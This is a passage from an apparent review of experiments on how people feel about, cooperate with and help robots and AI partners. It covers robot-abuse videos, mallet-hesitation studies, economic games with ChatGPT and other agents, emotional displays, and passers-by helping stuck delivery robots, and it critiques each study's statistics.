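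Some apparent concern is closer to returning a favour. Tsumura and Yamada (2025), in *The role of individual recognition in shaping empathy and trust*, gave 392 people in Japan 50 seconds to type 150 random letters alongside four animated agents. Nobody was expected to finish. Half the participants then read that the green agent had typed the rest for them. They rated their willingness to do some of the agents' typing at 45 out of 100 on average, against 37 for those who received no help. Their trust in the green agent also rose more. Their empathy for it stayed level, while the other group's empathy fell by about one point on a 60-point scale.

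Tsumura and Yamada also tested whether people care more about an agent they can tell apart from the rest. For half the participants, the four agents had different colours, and for the others, all four were green. This made no difference to trust, empathy or willingness to help. But colour gives an agent little individual identity, and the encounter lasted only a few minutes, so the result is weak evidence about a team that has worked with one robot for a year and can recognise it by its dents.

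### Watching someone abuse a robot

Videos of abuse provoke stronger feelings. For *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 201 people each watched about 35 seconds of someone mistreating one of three robots, while software read their facial expressions through a webcam. One video showed a person breaking the legs off a six-legged "spider" one at a time. In another, people kicked and shoved a two-legged robot until it fell over. In the third, people hit, pushed and taunted a more human-like robot made by Unitree.

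| Robot | Perceived humanness | Anger, self-reported | Guilt, self-reported | Brief angry expressions per viewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 2.01 | 3.04 | 2.70 | 0.01 |
| Two-legged | 2.52 | 4.19 | 3.46 | 0.42 |
| Unitree | 2.76 | 4.12 | 3.15 | 0.06 |

Viewers found the two-legged robot the eeriest of the three, yet they were at least as angry on its behalf as on the Unitree robot's. Yang and colleagues conclude that eeriness does not suppress the urge to protect a robot and may even strengthen it. The videos are a poor test of this because the robots differed in how they were abused as well as in their bodies. Watching a robot get kicked over and keep getting up may be more upsetting than watching one be dismantled, whatever it looks like. Watching harm can also lead people to attribute pain to the victim, so viewers need not have attributed a mind to the robot before the abuse made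 them angry. It is also unclear what type of body the Unitree robot represents, since the paper calls it humanoid when describing the method and four-legged when analyzing what viewers wrote.

The written answers matter more here because they show whom people were worried about. Some viewers pitied the robot. Others objected to the waste of property, or thought that anyone who bullies a machine would probably treat people badly too. Someone who reasons this way may want laws against robot abuse while giving the robot's welfare no weight (w = 0), so support for protecting robots is weak evidence of concern for robots.

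### Telling people to strike a robot

Some researchers tell people to damage a robot and measure how long they take to obey. They assume that people who feel for the robot will hesitate. This measure has an advantage over questionnaires because few participants will think to adjust a delay of a few seconds to make a good impression.

*Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction* (Darling, Nandy and Breazeal, 2015) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. Each of 101 people watched a Hexbug Nano, a small insect-like toy robot. The experimenter then fixed it to a board, handed the participant a mallet and told them to strike it. Before this, a third of the participants had read about Frank, who was friendly but easily distracted, liked red best and had been excited since playing with some other bugs. Another third had read about an unnamed "object" that had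 been around the lab for months, had recently got out of the building and had behaved oddly since. The rest had read nothing.

People waited an average of 3.53 seconds if they had read nothing, 5.44 seconds if they had read about Frank and 6.06 seconds if they had read about the object. Darling and colleagues gave anyone who refused a time one second longer than that of the slowest person who obeyed. Waits after each story were just significantly longer than waits after no story, but only because the researchers used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. The usual two-tailed tests would have given p-values of about 0.09.

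In *Who's Johnny?*, Darling (2015) takes the experiment as a sign that human-like framing, such as a personified name or story, can affect how people respond to robots. The results are better evidence for an effect of the story than of the name. People hesitated at least as long before hitting the object whose story gave it no name, favourite colour or excitement as they did before hitting Frank, and the two stories did not differ significantly. A history may be enough to make a toy seem like more than a toy. People may also have hesitated because the story about an escaped object puzzled them and they needed a moment to work out why they were being asked to hit it.

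Movement had no significant effect (4.84 seconds for robots that had moved, 5.13 for those that hadn't), although many researchers expect it to make robots seem alive. The stories made a difference mainly when the toy hadn't moved, with times of 6.45 seconds with a story and 2.58 without. When it had moved, the times were 5.05 and 4.44 seconds. Darling and colleagues suggest that some people may dislike insects, or that the toy's simple movements may have been disappointing after the story.

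Their best evidence that hesitation reflects concern comes from a personality questionnaire. People who scored high on empathic concern, a general tendency to feel compassion for others, waited 6.39 seconds, while people who scored low waited 3.55. Hesitation did not differ significantly with scores for getting absorbed in fiction or becoming distressed at other people's troubles. Among people who saw a motionless toy, empathic concern went with longer hesitation if they had read a story (a correlation of 0.37) but not if they had read nothing (−0.12). This fits the idea that the stories gave compassionate people something to feel compassion for. But the researchers could not randomly assign empathic concern, and compassionate people may differ in other ways, such as disliking violence of any kind. The researchers also did not measure whether anyone thought the toy could feel.

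In *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, Riddoch and Cross (2021) interviewed 65 adults in Glasgow, aged 18 to 83, about why they had hesitated to hit a robot. The participants first spent about ten minutes with Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall, which performed some tai chi and took down a shopping list. An experimenter then told each person that the robot was "shatterproof", asked them to hit it hard on the head once, and stopped them as soon as they stood up to do it.

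Many of the reasons for hesitating had nothing to do with the robot's feelings. Thirty people said they had needed time to take in the instruction, 25 were thinking about the cost, and 18 were surprised by the mallet, which some had expected to be plastic. Thirteen worried about how the robot might react, including by hitting back. Six wondered whether it was all a joke. Seven had been working out how to do the most damage, so hesitation time alone can't distinguish enthusiasm from pity.

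A toy bug costs much less than a Pepper, so worries about money probably matter less in the experiment by Darling and colleagues. Surprise and confusion affect both experiments, but they should affect people equally whatever story they read. A difference between randomly assigned groups can therefore be informative even if the raw number of seconds is not. The stories are a problem only if they add to the confusion, as the one about the escaped object may have done.

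### Caring about a robot while denying that it feels

The interviews also show that people can attribute human qualities to a robot without feeling connected to it. Of the 65 people, 33 described Pepper as a social presence or as having a gender, emotions or the ability to feel pain, but only 16 said they felt a connection with it. At least 17 people therefore described it in these terms without reporting a connection. They may still have felt concern for it, since a person can pity a stranger, but the finding fits the weak results that Schömbs and colleagues got from a humanoid body.

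Some people also felt concern for machines that they didn't think could feel. Twenty-four of the people Riddoch and Cross interviewed described a conflict between knowing that Pepper was a machine and feeling upset, anxious or guilty about hitting it. One described feeling fond and protective, but added, "I know that it's got no emotions." In Li and colleagues' experiment, a participant who comforted the emoji-using chatbot said that it couldn't really feel. Several people who watched the spider robot lose its legs told Yang and colleagues that they felt sorry for it but called their reaction irrational.

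These people are hard to explain if concern simply follows from belief in a mind. A sad voice or a pleading phrase may trigger sympathy directly, before any belief forms, much as a film can make people cry over characters they know are invented. Or people who say "it has no feelings" may be rounding a small probability down to zero. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that a blow would hurt the robot, and that the pain would amount to 20 units if it did. The expected harm is 1 unit. That person could honestly tell an interviewer that robots don't feel and still prefer not to hit one when hitting it would achieve nothing.

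The two explanations lead to different advice. Reminding people that a robot feels nothing should reduce concern that rests on a small doubt, but it may do little against sympathy that never depended on belief. In that case, the remedy would be to change the voice or the phrase. Oudah and colleagues' written statements show that telling people about a machine's feelings can change how they treat it, but their robots did not plead or tremble. An experiment that combined an explicit denial of feeling with a frightened voice would help separate the two explanations.

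Either way, people may readily act against this kind of concern when asked. All but three of the 65 people in Glasgow agreed to hit Pepper when a researcher politely asked them to, and 44 stood up without protest. Thirty-seven said they hadn't wanted to do it but believed that the experiment required it.

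## Cooperation with machine partners in economic games

People who comfort a chatbot or spare a robot usually get nothing back. But in some tasks, such as a stag hunt, a person and a machine do well only if both commit to the same plan. Concern for the machine can then help the person too.

### Concern in a stag hunt

Suppose a person and a machine play a stag hunt. Each gets 8 points if both hunt the stag, a player who hunts the hare gets 5, and a player who hunts the stag alone gets 0. If the machine hunts the stag with probability p, the person averages 8p points by hunting the stag and 5 by hunting the hare. A self-interested person therefore does better with the stag only if p is above 5/8, or 62.5%.

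Now suppose the person also gives the machine's points a weight of w. If the machine hunts the hare, it gets 5 whatever the person does. If it hunts the stag, it gets 8 with the person's help and 0 without it. The person's two options are then worth

stag: 8p + w[8p + 5(1 − p)]

hare: 5 + w[5(1 − p)]

The machine's 5(1 − p) appears in both lines and cancels out, which leaves the stag as the better choice when 8p(1 + w) is more than 5, or

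p > 5/(8(1 + w))

At w = 0.25 the person needs only 50% confidence in the machine, and at w = 1 about 31%.

Concern for the machine helps in a stag hunt because both players' scores rise together. If the machine hunts the stag, a person who joins it raises the machine's score from 0 to 8 and their own from 5 to 8. In a single round of a prisoner's dilemma, cooperating always lowers the person's own score, and concern only makes them more willing to accept the loss.

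Even in a stag hunt, concern for a machine can lead people to cooperate when doing so earns them fewer points. A person who values the machine's points as much as their own (w = 1) will hunt the stag with a machine that joins in only 35% of the time. They can expect 2.8 points from this, while hunting the hare would earn 5. Resentment makes people less willing to cooperate. At w = −0.25, the person must be 83% confident that the machine will join in. Below w = −0.375, even certainty is not enough, because the person would rather take 5 points and leave the machine with nothing than see both get 8.

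### Exploiting machines that cooperate

In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) tested two explanations for why people cooperate less with machines. People might distrust machines and expect to be let down, or they might take advantage of a machine they expect to cooperate. Because these explanations predict different beliefs, the researchers recorded participants' choices and asked what they expected their partner to do.

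The researchers ran nine experiments with a total of 1,975 people recruited from an online labour market. Participants played a game once, for real money, with either an anonymous human or an AI that imitated the choices of human players. In the first four experiments, the researchers told participants, truthfully, that the AI's developers were building it to reason much like humans do.

In the trust game, the first player could end the game, leaving both players with 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player then chose between 70 points each and 100 for themselves with nothing for the first player. In the prisoner's dilemma, players got 70 each if both cooperated and 30 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 100 and the cooperator got nothing. Chicken had the same scoring, except that mutual defection left both players with nothing and a lone cooperator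 got 20. In the stag hunt, players got 100 each if both hunted the stag. A player who hunted the hare got 50, and one who hunted the stag alone got nothing.

| Game | Cooperated with human | Cooperated with AI | Expected human to cooperate | Expected AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, opener | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, responder | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
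| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

The responders provide the best evidence of exploitation. They already knew that their partner had cooperated, so distrust cannot explain why some kept the points. By the formula for concern, a responder should split the points if 70 + 70w is more than 100, that is, if w is above 0.43. Three quarters of responders split the points with a human, and one third did so with an AI.

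In Chicken, a player who expects the partner to defect does best by cooperating, which earns 20 points instead of none. Distrust of machines should therefore make people cooperate more with them than with humans, but they cooperated less.

The stag hunt tests whether people simply want to beat machines. A player who expects the AI to hunt the stag can finish ahead of it by taking the hare, but gives up 50 points to do so. Few people were willing to do this. Among those who expected their partner to cooperate, 91% cooperated with the AI and 98% with a human. Karpus and colleagues attribute the gap to people being less sure of their predictions about the AI.

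The last experiment used a new game to see how people respond to an act of kindness. If a player took a chance on the partner, and the partner then took a risk for no possible gain, the player could split the money equally at $1 each or keep $2 and leave the partner with nothing. With a human partner, 43% split the money, compared with 22% with an AI. Those who kept everything felt less guilty if the partner was an AI. Someone thinking only of payoffs would split the money only if w were above 1, and it seems unlikely that 43% of people cared more about a stranger's dollar than about their own. Many were probably returning a favour, and fewer felt they owed one to a machine.

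The results for the two simultaneous dilemmas, the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, are less secure than those for responders. The researchers used one-tailed tests for both; two-tailed tests would have given p-values of about 0.055 and 0.051. When they repeated two of the games with a different description of the AI, exploitation appeared again in the trust game (422 people) but was weaker in Chicken (214 people). The stag hunt result does not rule out a machine penalty in that game, because with about 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from roughly 5 points in the AI's favour to 16 points in the human's.

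A more basic difficulty is that an AI has no use for money. A responder who takes all 100 points from an AI rather than a human may reasonably think that nobody has lost anything. In some of the repeat experiments, participants read that the AI earned money for an institution, and they still exploited it in the trust game. But many people would feel less bad about taking two dollars from an institution than from a person.

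### When a person collects the machine's winnings

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, avoided this difficulty by having ChatGPT play on behalf of another participant, who received the winnings. 2,905 people played five games, and 647 others tried to tell ChatGPT's decisions from human ones. The comparison between human and machine partners uses data from 1,936 players who made a separate choice for each.

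People cooperated less with ChatGPT than with a human, even though a person would bear the loss in either case. In the prisoner's dilemma, 49% cooperated with ChatGPT and 56% with a human. In the stag hunt, 70% cooperated with ChatGPT and 76% with a human. The six-point gap in the stag hunt matches the one Karpus and colleagues found, and the larger sample leaves little doubt that it is real. The machine penalty therefore extends to a game in which nobody can profit by letting down a partner who cooperates, though it is small there.

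Exploitation was much milder than in the 2021 trust game. People who had been trusted with money could return up to 6 units, and they returned an average of 2.35 when ChatGPT had made the decision to trust them and 2.55 when a human had, a difference of about 8%. In the 2021 game, the share of responders who split the points with an AI was less than half the share who split them with a human. The two games are not identical, but the contrast suggests that much of the exploitation in 2021 depended on there being no person at the other end.

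Dvorak and colleagues also found the distrust that was missing from the earlier experiments. In the trust game, 74% of people sent money to a human and 62% sent it to ChatGPT. The distrust was clearest in a coordination game, in which both players picked one of five planets and got 5 units each if they matched and 2 each if they didn't. Neither player could gain by mismatching, so there was no risk of exploitation. Yet only 60% picked the most popular planet when playing with ChatGPT, compared with 69% when playing with a human. They seem to have been unsure what ChatGPT would pick.

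Their caution was partly justified. ChatGPT rarely picked the popular planet, and it returned so little in the trust game that sending it money was a poor investment. But it always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, so anyone who doubted it and took the safe option in the stag hunt earned less than they would have by cooperating.

The study's design and timing may affect the size of the gap. Each player chose for both a human and ChatGPT in the same game, so some may have treated them differently because the question seemed to call for it. The version of ChatGPT also dated from January 2023, when only about half the participants had ever used it. But the gap was no smaller among those who had, so familiarity alone may not remove it.

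People's behavior seems to depend on whether they know that their partner is a machine. When players could not tell whether they faced a person or ChatGPT, they behaved as they did with people, although they expected others to delegate decisions to ChatGPT. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes a 2019 experiment that separated a partner's real identity from what participants were told about it. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but this advantage disappeared when people learned that they were playing with a bot.

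People's expectations of machines vary between studies. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022), six players had to raise 120 units over ten rounds or face a 90% chance of losing whatever they had left. Participants in groups that mixed people with software agents wrongly believed that the agents contributed less than people. Karpus and colleagues, who said their AI was being built to reason like a human, found equal expectations of AI and people. That description probably doesn't explain the result, because expectations were no lower in repeat experiments in which half the participants learned nothing about how the AI reasoned. Expectations may depend more on the task, and perhaps on the country. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025) reports that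 people in some cultures do not exploit algorithms.

### Many studies together, and games in groups

*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined 146 studies in which people dealt with either a human or an agent that performed equally well. People were less generous towards agents, for example sharing less in dictator games, and this difference was medium to large. They also felt less guilty and less bound by moral standards. But they were about as willing to take a risk on an agent as on a human, and there was strong statistical evidence that this kind of trust did not differ.

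People relied on the agents but did less for them, which fits the exploitation account well. The results fit the machine penalty less well, because Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference in what they call strategic economic behaviour, meaning deliberate choices in games where each player's result depends on the other. The effects in this category did not vary significantly between studies, which counts against the idea that a penalty in some games cancelled out a bonus in others. How the researchers divided game choices into "prosocial" and "strategic" behaviour may matter more. The studies they combined ended in 2024, before the large ChatGPT experiment.

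The penalty may also shrink when the machine is one member of a group. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) analysed the choices of 236 people who played in groups of three humans and one bot. Some groups read that the fourth player was human and others that it was an AI. In each of ten rounds, each player had 100 tokens and decided how many to put into a shared account. The game then increased the account by half and divided it equally among all four players. The bot contributed everything, contributed nothing or matched the group's previous average.

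The label made no detectable difference to how much people contributed, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than about 4 tokens. The best predictors of a person's contribution were the group's contribution and their own in the previous round. The label also made no difference in a prisoner's dilemma that participants later played with someone from their group.

Mutzner and colleagues suggest that this happened because players saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell what the AI had contributed or single it out to reward, punish or exploit. The payoffs offer another reason. Each token a person contributes costs them 0.625 tokens, after their own share is returned, and gives each of the other three players 0.375. Someone who cares equally about three human partners should contribute if w is above 0.56. If one partner is a machine they don't care about at all, the threshold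 rises only to 0.83, because two other people still benefit, whereas in a two-player game no other person would.

### Faces and emotions

People cooperate less when they know a partner is a machine, so designers might try to make up the difference by giving the machine a face or a display of emotion. In *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, de Melo and Terada (2019) tested this with 945 people in the United States and Japan. Each played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma for tickets in a $30 lottery. Participants believed their partner was either a person or a machine, but the partner was always a program that defected in the first round and then copied the participant's previous move.

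The partner had a virtual face that looked typical of either the participant's own country or the other one, and it followed one of three patterns of emotion. A cooperative partner showed joy when both players cooperated and regret when it had exploited the participant. A competitive partner showed joy when it had exploited the participant and regret when both players cooperated. A neutral partner showed no emotion.

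When a partner's face looked foreign, people cooperated in 41% of rounds with a supposed human and 34% with a machine. There was no significant gap when the face looked like one from their own country. For foreign faces, the gap also disappeared when the partner showed cooperative emotion, but it remained when the emotion was competitive or neutral.

These results are encouraging for designers, but they don't show that a familiar face makes people treat machines as well as they would otherwise treat humans. When partners showed no emotion, people tended to cooperate less with humans from their own country than with foreign ones, so the gap between humans and machines may have narrowed partly because people treated humans worse. De Melo and Terada also analysed foreign and familiar faces separately, and finding a significant gap in one analysis but not the other is weak evidence that the two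 gaps differ. People cooperated in about 45% of rounds with partners who showed cooperative emotions, 38% with partners who showed no emotion, and 29% with partners who showed competitive emotions. The difference between the first two was not significant, so the evidence that gloating reduces cooperation relative to smiling is stronger than the evidence that smiling increases it relative to a neutral face.

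People do not automatically cooperate with a robot they meet in person, either. In *Human–Robot Cooperation in Economic Games*, Hsieh, Chaudhury and Cross (2023) had 70 people play 20 rounds against Cozmo, a palm-sized robot with a small screen for a face. The experimenter said that Cozmo's memory would be erased if it lost. Cozmo shared its coins in a randomly chosen half of the rounds.

The researchers varied the incentive to cooperate, which they measured with an index called K:

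K = (R − P)/(T − S)

R is what each player gets if both cooperate, P what each gets if both defect, T what a lone defector gets and S what a lone cooperator gets. In one version these were 7, 1, 10 and 0 coins, so K was 0.6. In the other they were 6, 4, 10 and 0, so K was 0.2. In the first round, 80% of people cooperated when K was high and 57% when it was low. Over all 20 rounds, the averages were 40% and 34%, which no longer differed significantly.

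With the high-K payoffs, sharing with a robot that shares half the time costs 2 coins per round on average and gives the robot 8. Anyone with w above 0.25 should therefore share every time. Few people came close to doing so, even though they had heard that Cozmo's memory was at stake. Participants mostly copied Cozmo's choice from the previous round, and they were more willing to share when they already had a good score. One participant described trying to keep a ten-coin lead over the robot.

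They also overestimated how much thought went into Cozmo's play. Of the 70 participants, 56 thought it had a strategy, and 24 of these thought it was responding to their choices. Believing that Cozmo planned its moves may have given people a reason to punish it when it kept its coins. People with a stronger general tendency to anthropomorphize did cooperate slightly more, but the result was only just significant (p = 0.046) and came from an exploratory analysis of three traits. The experiment had no human partner for comparison, so it cannot show whether there was a machine penalty.

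### Human-like robots when money is plentiful or scarce

Zanatto, Patacchiola and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating cooperation with robotic peers*, found that the same human-like behaviour could help or hurt cooperation. Each of 96 people played an investment game with a Nao robot as partner. In each round, the person and the robot had 10 units each and chose how much to invest with a "banker", another Nao. Both could revise their choices after seeing each other's. The game tripled the total invested, and the banker returned part of it in equal shares, minus a penalty that grew with the difference between the two investments.

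The partner robot talked, pointed and looked at half the participants, while for the others it stared at its screen in silence. The banker was also either generous, returning more than the players had invested, or mean, returning less. The researchers counted a person as cooperating in a round if they moved their investment closer to the robot's final choice, or if the robot had matched their investment and they kept their investment the same.

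| Banker | Talking robot | Silent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Generous | 0.43 | 0.52 |

The figures are average shares of rounds in which people cooperated. With a mean banker, people cooperated more with the talking robot, and with a generous banker they cooperated more with the silent one. Both differences appeared when the partner robot adjusted its investment towards the person's, but talking made no significant difference when the robot kept to its own plan.

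Zanatto and colleagues suggest that people want a machine to behave like a machine when things are going well, and look for a more human partner when they are not. But they also point out that they could have counted an attempt to help both players earn more as a failure to cooperate. With a generous banker, the best plan is to invest as much as possible, so lowering an investment to get closer to the robot's smaller one is a mistake. People may have invested more to show the talking robot what to do, because it seemed able to understand the signal.

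People rated the talking robot as more trustworthy and credible whichever banker they had, so a better opinion of the robot did not reliably lead to more cooperation with it. They did not rate it as significantly more human-like on the questionnaire's anthropomorphism scale, which makes it harder to say that attributing a mind to the robot caused the difference.

The most direct warning about emotional robots comes from a coin game. *The Emotional Dilemma* (Becker, Rueda and colleagues, 2023) had students and other visitors to a university campus play 16 rounds with a humanoid robot called NICO. In each round, each player entrusted one to ten coins to the other, then decided whether to keep or return the coins they had received. Returned coins doubled in value for their owner. NICO returned the coins in every round except the eighth, after which it said that it had perhaps tried too hard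 to maximize its coins.

One version of the robot NICO cheered, smiled and opened its arms when people returned its coins, and moaned and hung its head when they kept them. The other version said much the same things with a neutral face and voice. People returned the emotional robot's coins in 71% of rounds and the neutral robot's in 82%. They also entrusted slightly fewer coins to the emotional robot (6.38 versus 6.88) and reported more anxiety with it.

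The reported p-value for the difference between 71% and 82% is 0.001, but the calculation appears to treat every round as a separate observation. The analysis included only 41 people, 20 with the emotional robot and 21 with the neutral one, and a person who keeps the coins in one round may well keep them in the next. If everyone had made the same choice in every round, the result would be about 14 people out of 20 against 17 out of 21, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The actual evidence is stronger than that but weaker than a p-value of 0.001 implies.

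Becker and colleagues argue that the emotional robot seemed less predictable, which made people anxious and reduced their trust, but their data give this explanation little support. Across participants, anxiety had almost no correlation with the number of coins entrusted (p = 0.86) and no significant correlation with cooperation (p = 0.42). People who were more eager to win cooperated less, and people who thought the robot was intelligent entrusted more coins. The experiment also encouraged competition, with a public leaderboard and an instruction to score more than the other participants.

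### Why the results conflict

The studies disagree partly because they made different comparisons. De Melo and Terada compared machines with supposedly human partners, so they could measure whether a face or an emotion reduced the machine penalty. The experiments with Nao and NICO compared two versions of a robot. They can show whether people cooperate less with an emotional robot than with a neutral one, but not whether people would cooperate more or less with a human than with either robot.

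The displays also gave people different information. In the prisoner's dilemma, a partner that shows regret after exploiting someone signals that it may cooperate next time. NICO showed joy or sadness in response to what the person did with its coins. People could learn from this that NICO reacted happily to getting coins back, which they could have guessed, but not whether it would return theirs. It nearly always did, so a friendly display could do little to reduce their uncertainty.

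People also seem to judge a partner's expressions by how the partner behaves. *The interplay of emotion expressions and strategy in promoting cooperation* reports that emotional expressions changed how much people cooperated with a partner that played generously, but had no effect when the partner played an extortionate strategy, which is designed to earn more than the other player. Participants apparently doubted that the extortionate partner's expressions were genuine. Similarly, talking made a difference in the investment game only when Nao adjusted to its partner.

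Among cooperative partners, whether seeming human helps may depend on whether people want the partner to change. If a silent robot already does the right thing, people have no reason to worry that it will stop. When the results are poor, they can hope that a robot that seems able to understand and respond will improve. This would explain why people preferred the silent Nao when the banker was generous, the talking Nao when the banker was mean, and the neutral NICO, which returned their coins in 15 of 16 rounds. It would also fit the finding that cooperative emotion worked in a program that opened by defecting. But the explanation came after the results, and because few people played with NICO, chance could account for some of the pattern.

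None of these experiments shows whether emotion works by making people care about the machine or by increasing their confidence in it. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 8, 5 and 0, a smile could lead someone with 55% confidence to hunt the stag either by raising w from 0 to 0.25 or by raising their confidence to 65% while w stays at 0. Either change would produce the same choice. Researchers could separate the two by asking people what they expect the machine to do, as Karpus and colleagues did, and by adding a dictator game, where confidence in the partner is irrelevant. Oudah and colleagues' written statements about pain affected giving in such a game, but it is still unclear whether a smile would.

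## Helping robots and working with them in teams

In the economic games, people could reward or punish a machine but could not help it do its part better. Outside the games they often can, for example by pushing a delivery robot out of a snowdrift or pressing the lift button for a guide robot without arms.

For concern to be of any use here, the person has to notice that the robot has stopped, work out what it was trying to do, and find the help worth giving. The concern weight, w, bears on the last step. Let c be what helping costs the person in time and trouble, and q the chance that they have understood the problem well enough for their help to work. If it works, the robot gains b, as the person imagines it, and the person gains s. Helping is worthwhile when

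q(s + wb) > c

Suppose c is 1, b is 10, and a passer-by has nothing to gain (s = 0). A passer-by who is only half sure what the robot needs will help if w is above 0.2. If the need is obvious, they will help if w is above 0.1. Someone who is following the robot and gains 3 by arriving (s = 3) will help even if w is 0 and they are only half sure what it needs. Clear information and a shared goal can take the place of concern, so it is hard to tell from helping alone whether people care about the robot.

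### Stating limitations or intentions

Cameron, Loh and colleagues (2016) compared two ways for a robot to explain why it needs help in *Robot-stated limitations but not intentions promote user assistance*. Each of 364 people watched one of four 90-second videos in which a wheeled robot guides a visitor to a robotics laboratory. The robot can't press lift buttons, so in every video it asks the visitor to press them. The videos differed in whether the robot also stated a limitation ("I can't quite reach the buttons"), an intention (to call the lift), both or neither.

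Stating limitations made it much clearer to viewers whether, when, why and how the visitor should help. They rated the ambiguity at 1.87 on average with these statements and 3.52 without them, on a seven-point scale. They also liked the robot more (3.77 against 3.24 on a five-point scale) and were slightly more willing to use it (4.57 against 4.26 out of 7). Stating intentions raised liking a little but had no significant effect on willingness. When no limitation was stated, stating intentions made the situation slightly more confusing, perhaps because anyone can guess why a robot needs the lift button pressed, but not why it doesn't press the button itself. Neither kind of statement changed how much viewers trusted the robot.

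The experiment measured less than the title suggests. Nobody had to press a button, and the questions about willingness were about using the robot, for instance in an unfamiliar building, not about helping it. The statements of limitations were also friendlier. They included "good thing you're here to do that for me" and a line in which the robot introduced itself as the visitor's tour guide, which isn't a limitation. In the statistical analysis, liking but not clarity accounted for the greater willingness, so the friendliness may have mattered more than the information.

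People's impressions from watching a robot may also be a poor guide to how they will see it when they work with it. *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm* (2026) compared observers' ratings of groups of robots with ratings by people who had joined those groups as team members. The overall pattern was the same, but team members gave lower ratings on both qualities to the groups that observers had found warmest and most competent, and higher ratings to those observers had found coldest and least competent. Some of this could be because extreme scores tend to move towards the middle when measured again.

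### Robots stuck in the street

Unlike the visitor in the lift, who wants to get to the laboratory, a pedestrian usually has no interest in whether a delivery robot reaches its customer. In *From Agent Autonomy to Casual Collaboration*, Yu, Hoggenmueller and Tomitsch (2024) took three predicaments from 177 TikTok videos of delivery robots: a robot that needs a push, one that can't press the button at a crossing, and one with an obstacle in its way. Seventeen people, most of them researchers, designers or design students, acted these out. One participant played the robot, sitting on a wheeled board inside a box with one-way film for walls. This participant had to get help without language, by moving the box, making sounds or waving a stick. Another played a pedestrian, who knew only their own destination.

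Pedestrians sometimes needed a short exchange to work out the robot's goal. One robot player turned towards the button at the crossing and stopped. The pedestrian pointed at the button and asked whether that was it. The robot backed away and rolled forward again, and the pedestrian pressed the button. Eight participants said that repetitive, obviously programmed movements made the robot easier to understand, and four thought of a stuck robot vacuum cleaner going back and forth. People can therefore infer what a robot is trying to do from behaviour that makes it seem more like a machine.

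Afterwards the participants explained why they had helped or walked on. Many gave more than one reason.

| Reason for helping | People | Reason for not helping | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8 | Robots should manage on their own | 10 |
| Satisfaction afterwards | 6 | Not their responsibility | 10 |
| Fun | 6 | Lack of expertise | 7 |
| A voucher or discount | 2 | Worry about safety | 6 |
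| | | Fear of trouble, such as breaking it | 5 |

Several reasons for walking on have little to do with a lack of sympathy. People who expect a robot to manage by itself may not realise that it is asking for help, which makes q low. People who worry that it might break or explode estimate a higher c. One participant objected to being "free labour" for a company but might have helped a robot that served a non-profit purpose. Four became more sympathetic when they learned that the robot had been stopped by something outside its control, such as an obstacle left by a person, rather than by a malfunction.

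Displays of emotion persuaded some people to help but put others off. Five robot players acted anxious, for example by shaking the stick, and three of the five pedestrians who had not helped at first then did so. But when robot players chased pedestrians or rubbed against them, the pedestrians backed away, and one called it "creepy". Another participant compared a sad robot to a street beggar and spoke of "emotional blackmail". People helped the failing shopping robot for longer when it told a sad story, but they had signed up to deal with it, whereas pedestrians can avoid a robot in the street.

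Everyone in the role-play knew that there was a colleague in the box, so the empathy figure is probably higher than it would be for a real robot. Yu and colleagues cite reports of unprompted help, in which passers-by pushed delivery robots through heavy snow in Estonia and moved obstacles out of their way. These reports probably overstate how common such help is, because people film and share the rescues but not the pedestrians who walk past.

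A field study suggests that people usually walk past a robot that needs help. In *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) put a remote-controlled robot that looked like a delivery robot in three public places over nine days and staged moments when it got stuck. A pair of lenses on top then flipped open, and anyone who bent down to look saw a picture of the obstacle and a request for help, which they could answer by speaking. The researchers hid the request this way to avoid pestering anyone. In the first days, most people walked past without paying much attention. Adding a waving flagpole didn't significantly increase attention, so the researchers tried a two-note beep as well. Most of the people who walked past never saw the request, so they hadn't refused to help. The result shows that a robot can lose a lot of help because people don't notice its request, whether or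 not they would have been concerned about it.

### Robots on one's own side

People on a robot's team have a reason to notice when it is in trouble, and they gain from its success. Being on the same team also changes how people treat a robot when its success is not at stake. Fraune found this in an experiment where 81 participants assigned blasts of noise to teammates and opponents. Of these, 45 played with small humanoid Nao robots that introduced themselves in English, and 36 played with iRobot Creates, which have the body of a robot vacuum cleaner and only beeped.

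Team membership had a larger effect on how people treated others than whether the others were human or robot. The effect sizes (partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1) were 0.59 for team membership and 0.18 for the difference between humans and robots. People gave less noise to robot teammates than to human opponents, even when the robots were beeping discs. The humanoid body narrowed the gap between the noise people gave to humans and to robots (p = 0.039), but did not significantly change how much they favoured robot teammates over human opponents (p = 0.39).

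People gave softer blasts to robot teammates that they considered more useful (a correlation of −0.33), felt more like a group with (−0.26) or rated higher on agency (−0.25). Fraune reports no significant link with perceived experience, whereas in the dictator games run by Oudah and colleagues, people gave more to bots that seemed to feel. People may think of a teammate more as a contributor than as a potential victim. All three correlations are modest, though, and people may rate a robot as useful because they feel loyal to it.

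The computer simulated every teammate's guesses, so the robots did nothing to help their teams. It showed only the team's average and let each team win half the rounds. The experiment is good evidence of loyalty to robots, but it could not show whether loyal teams guess better.

### A robot that admits its mistakes

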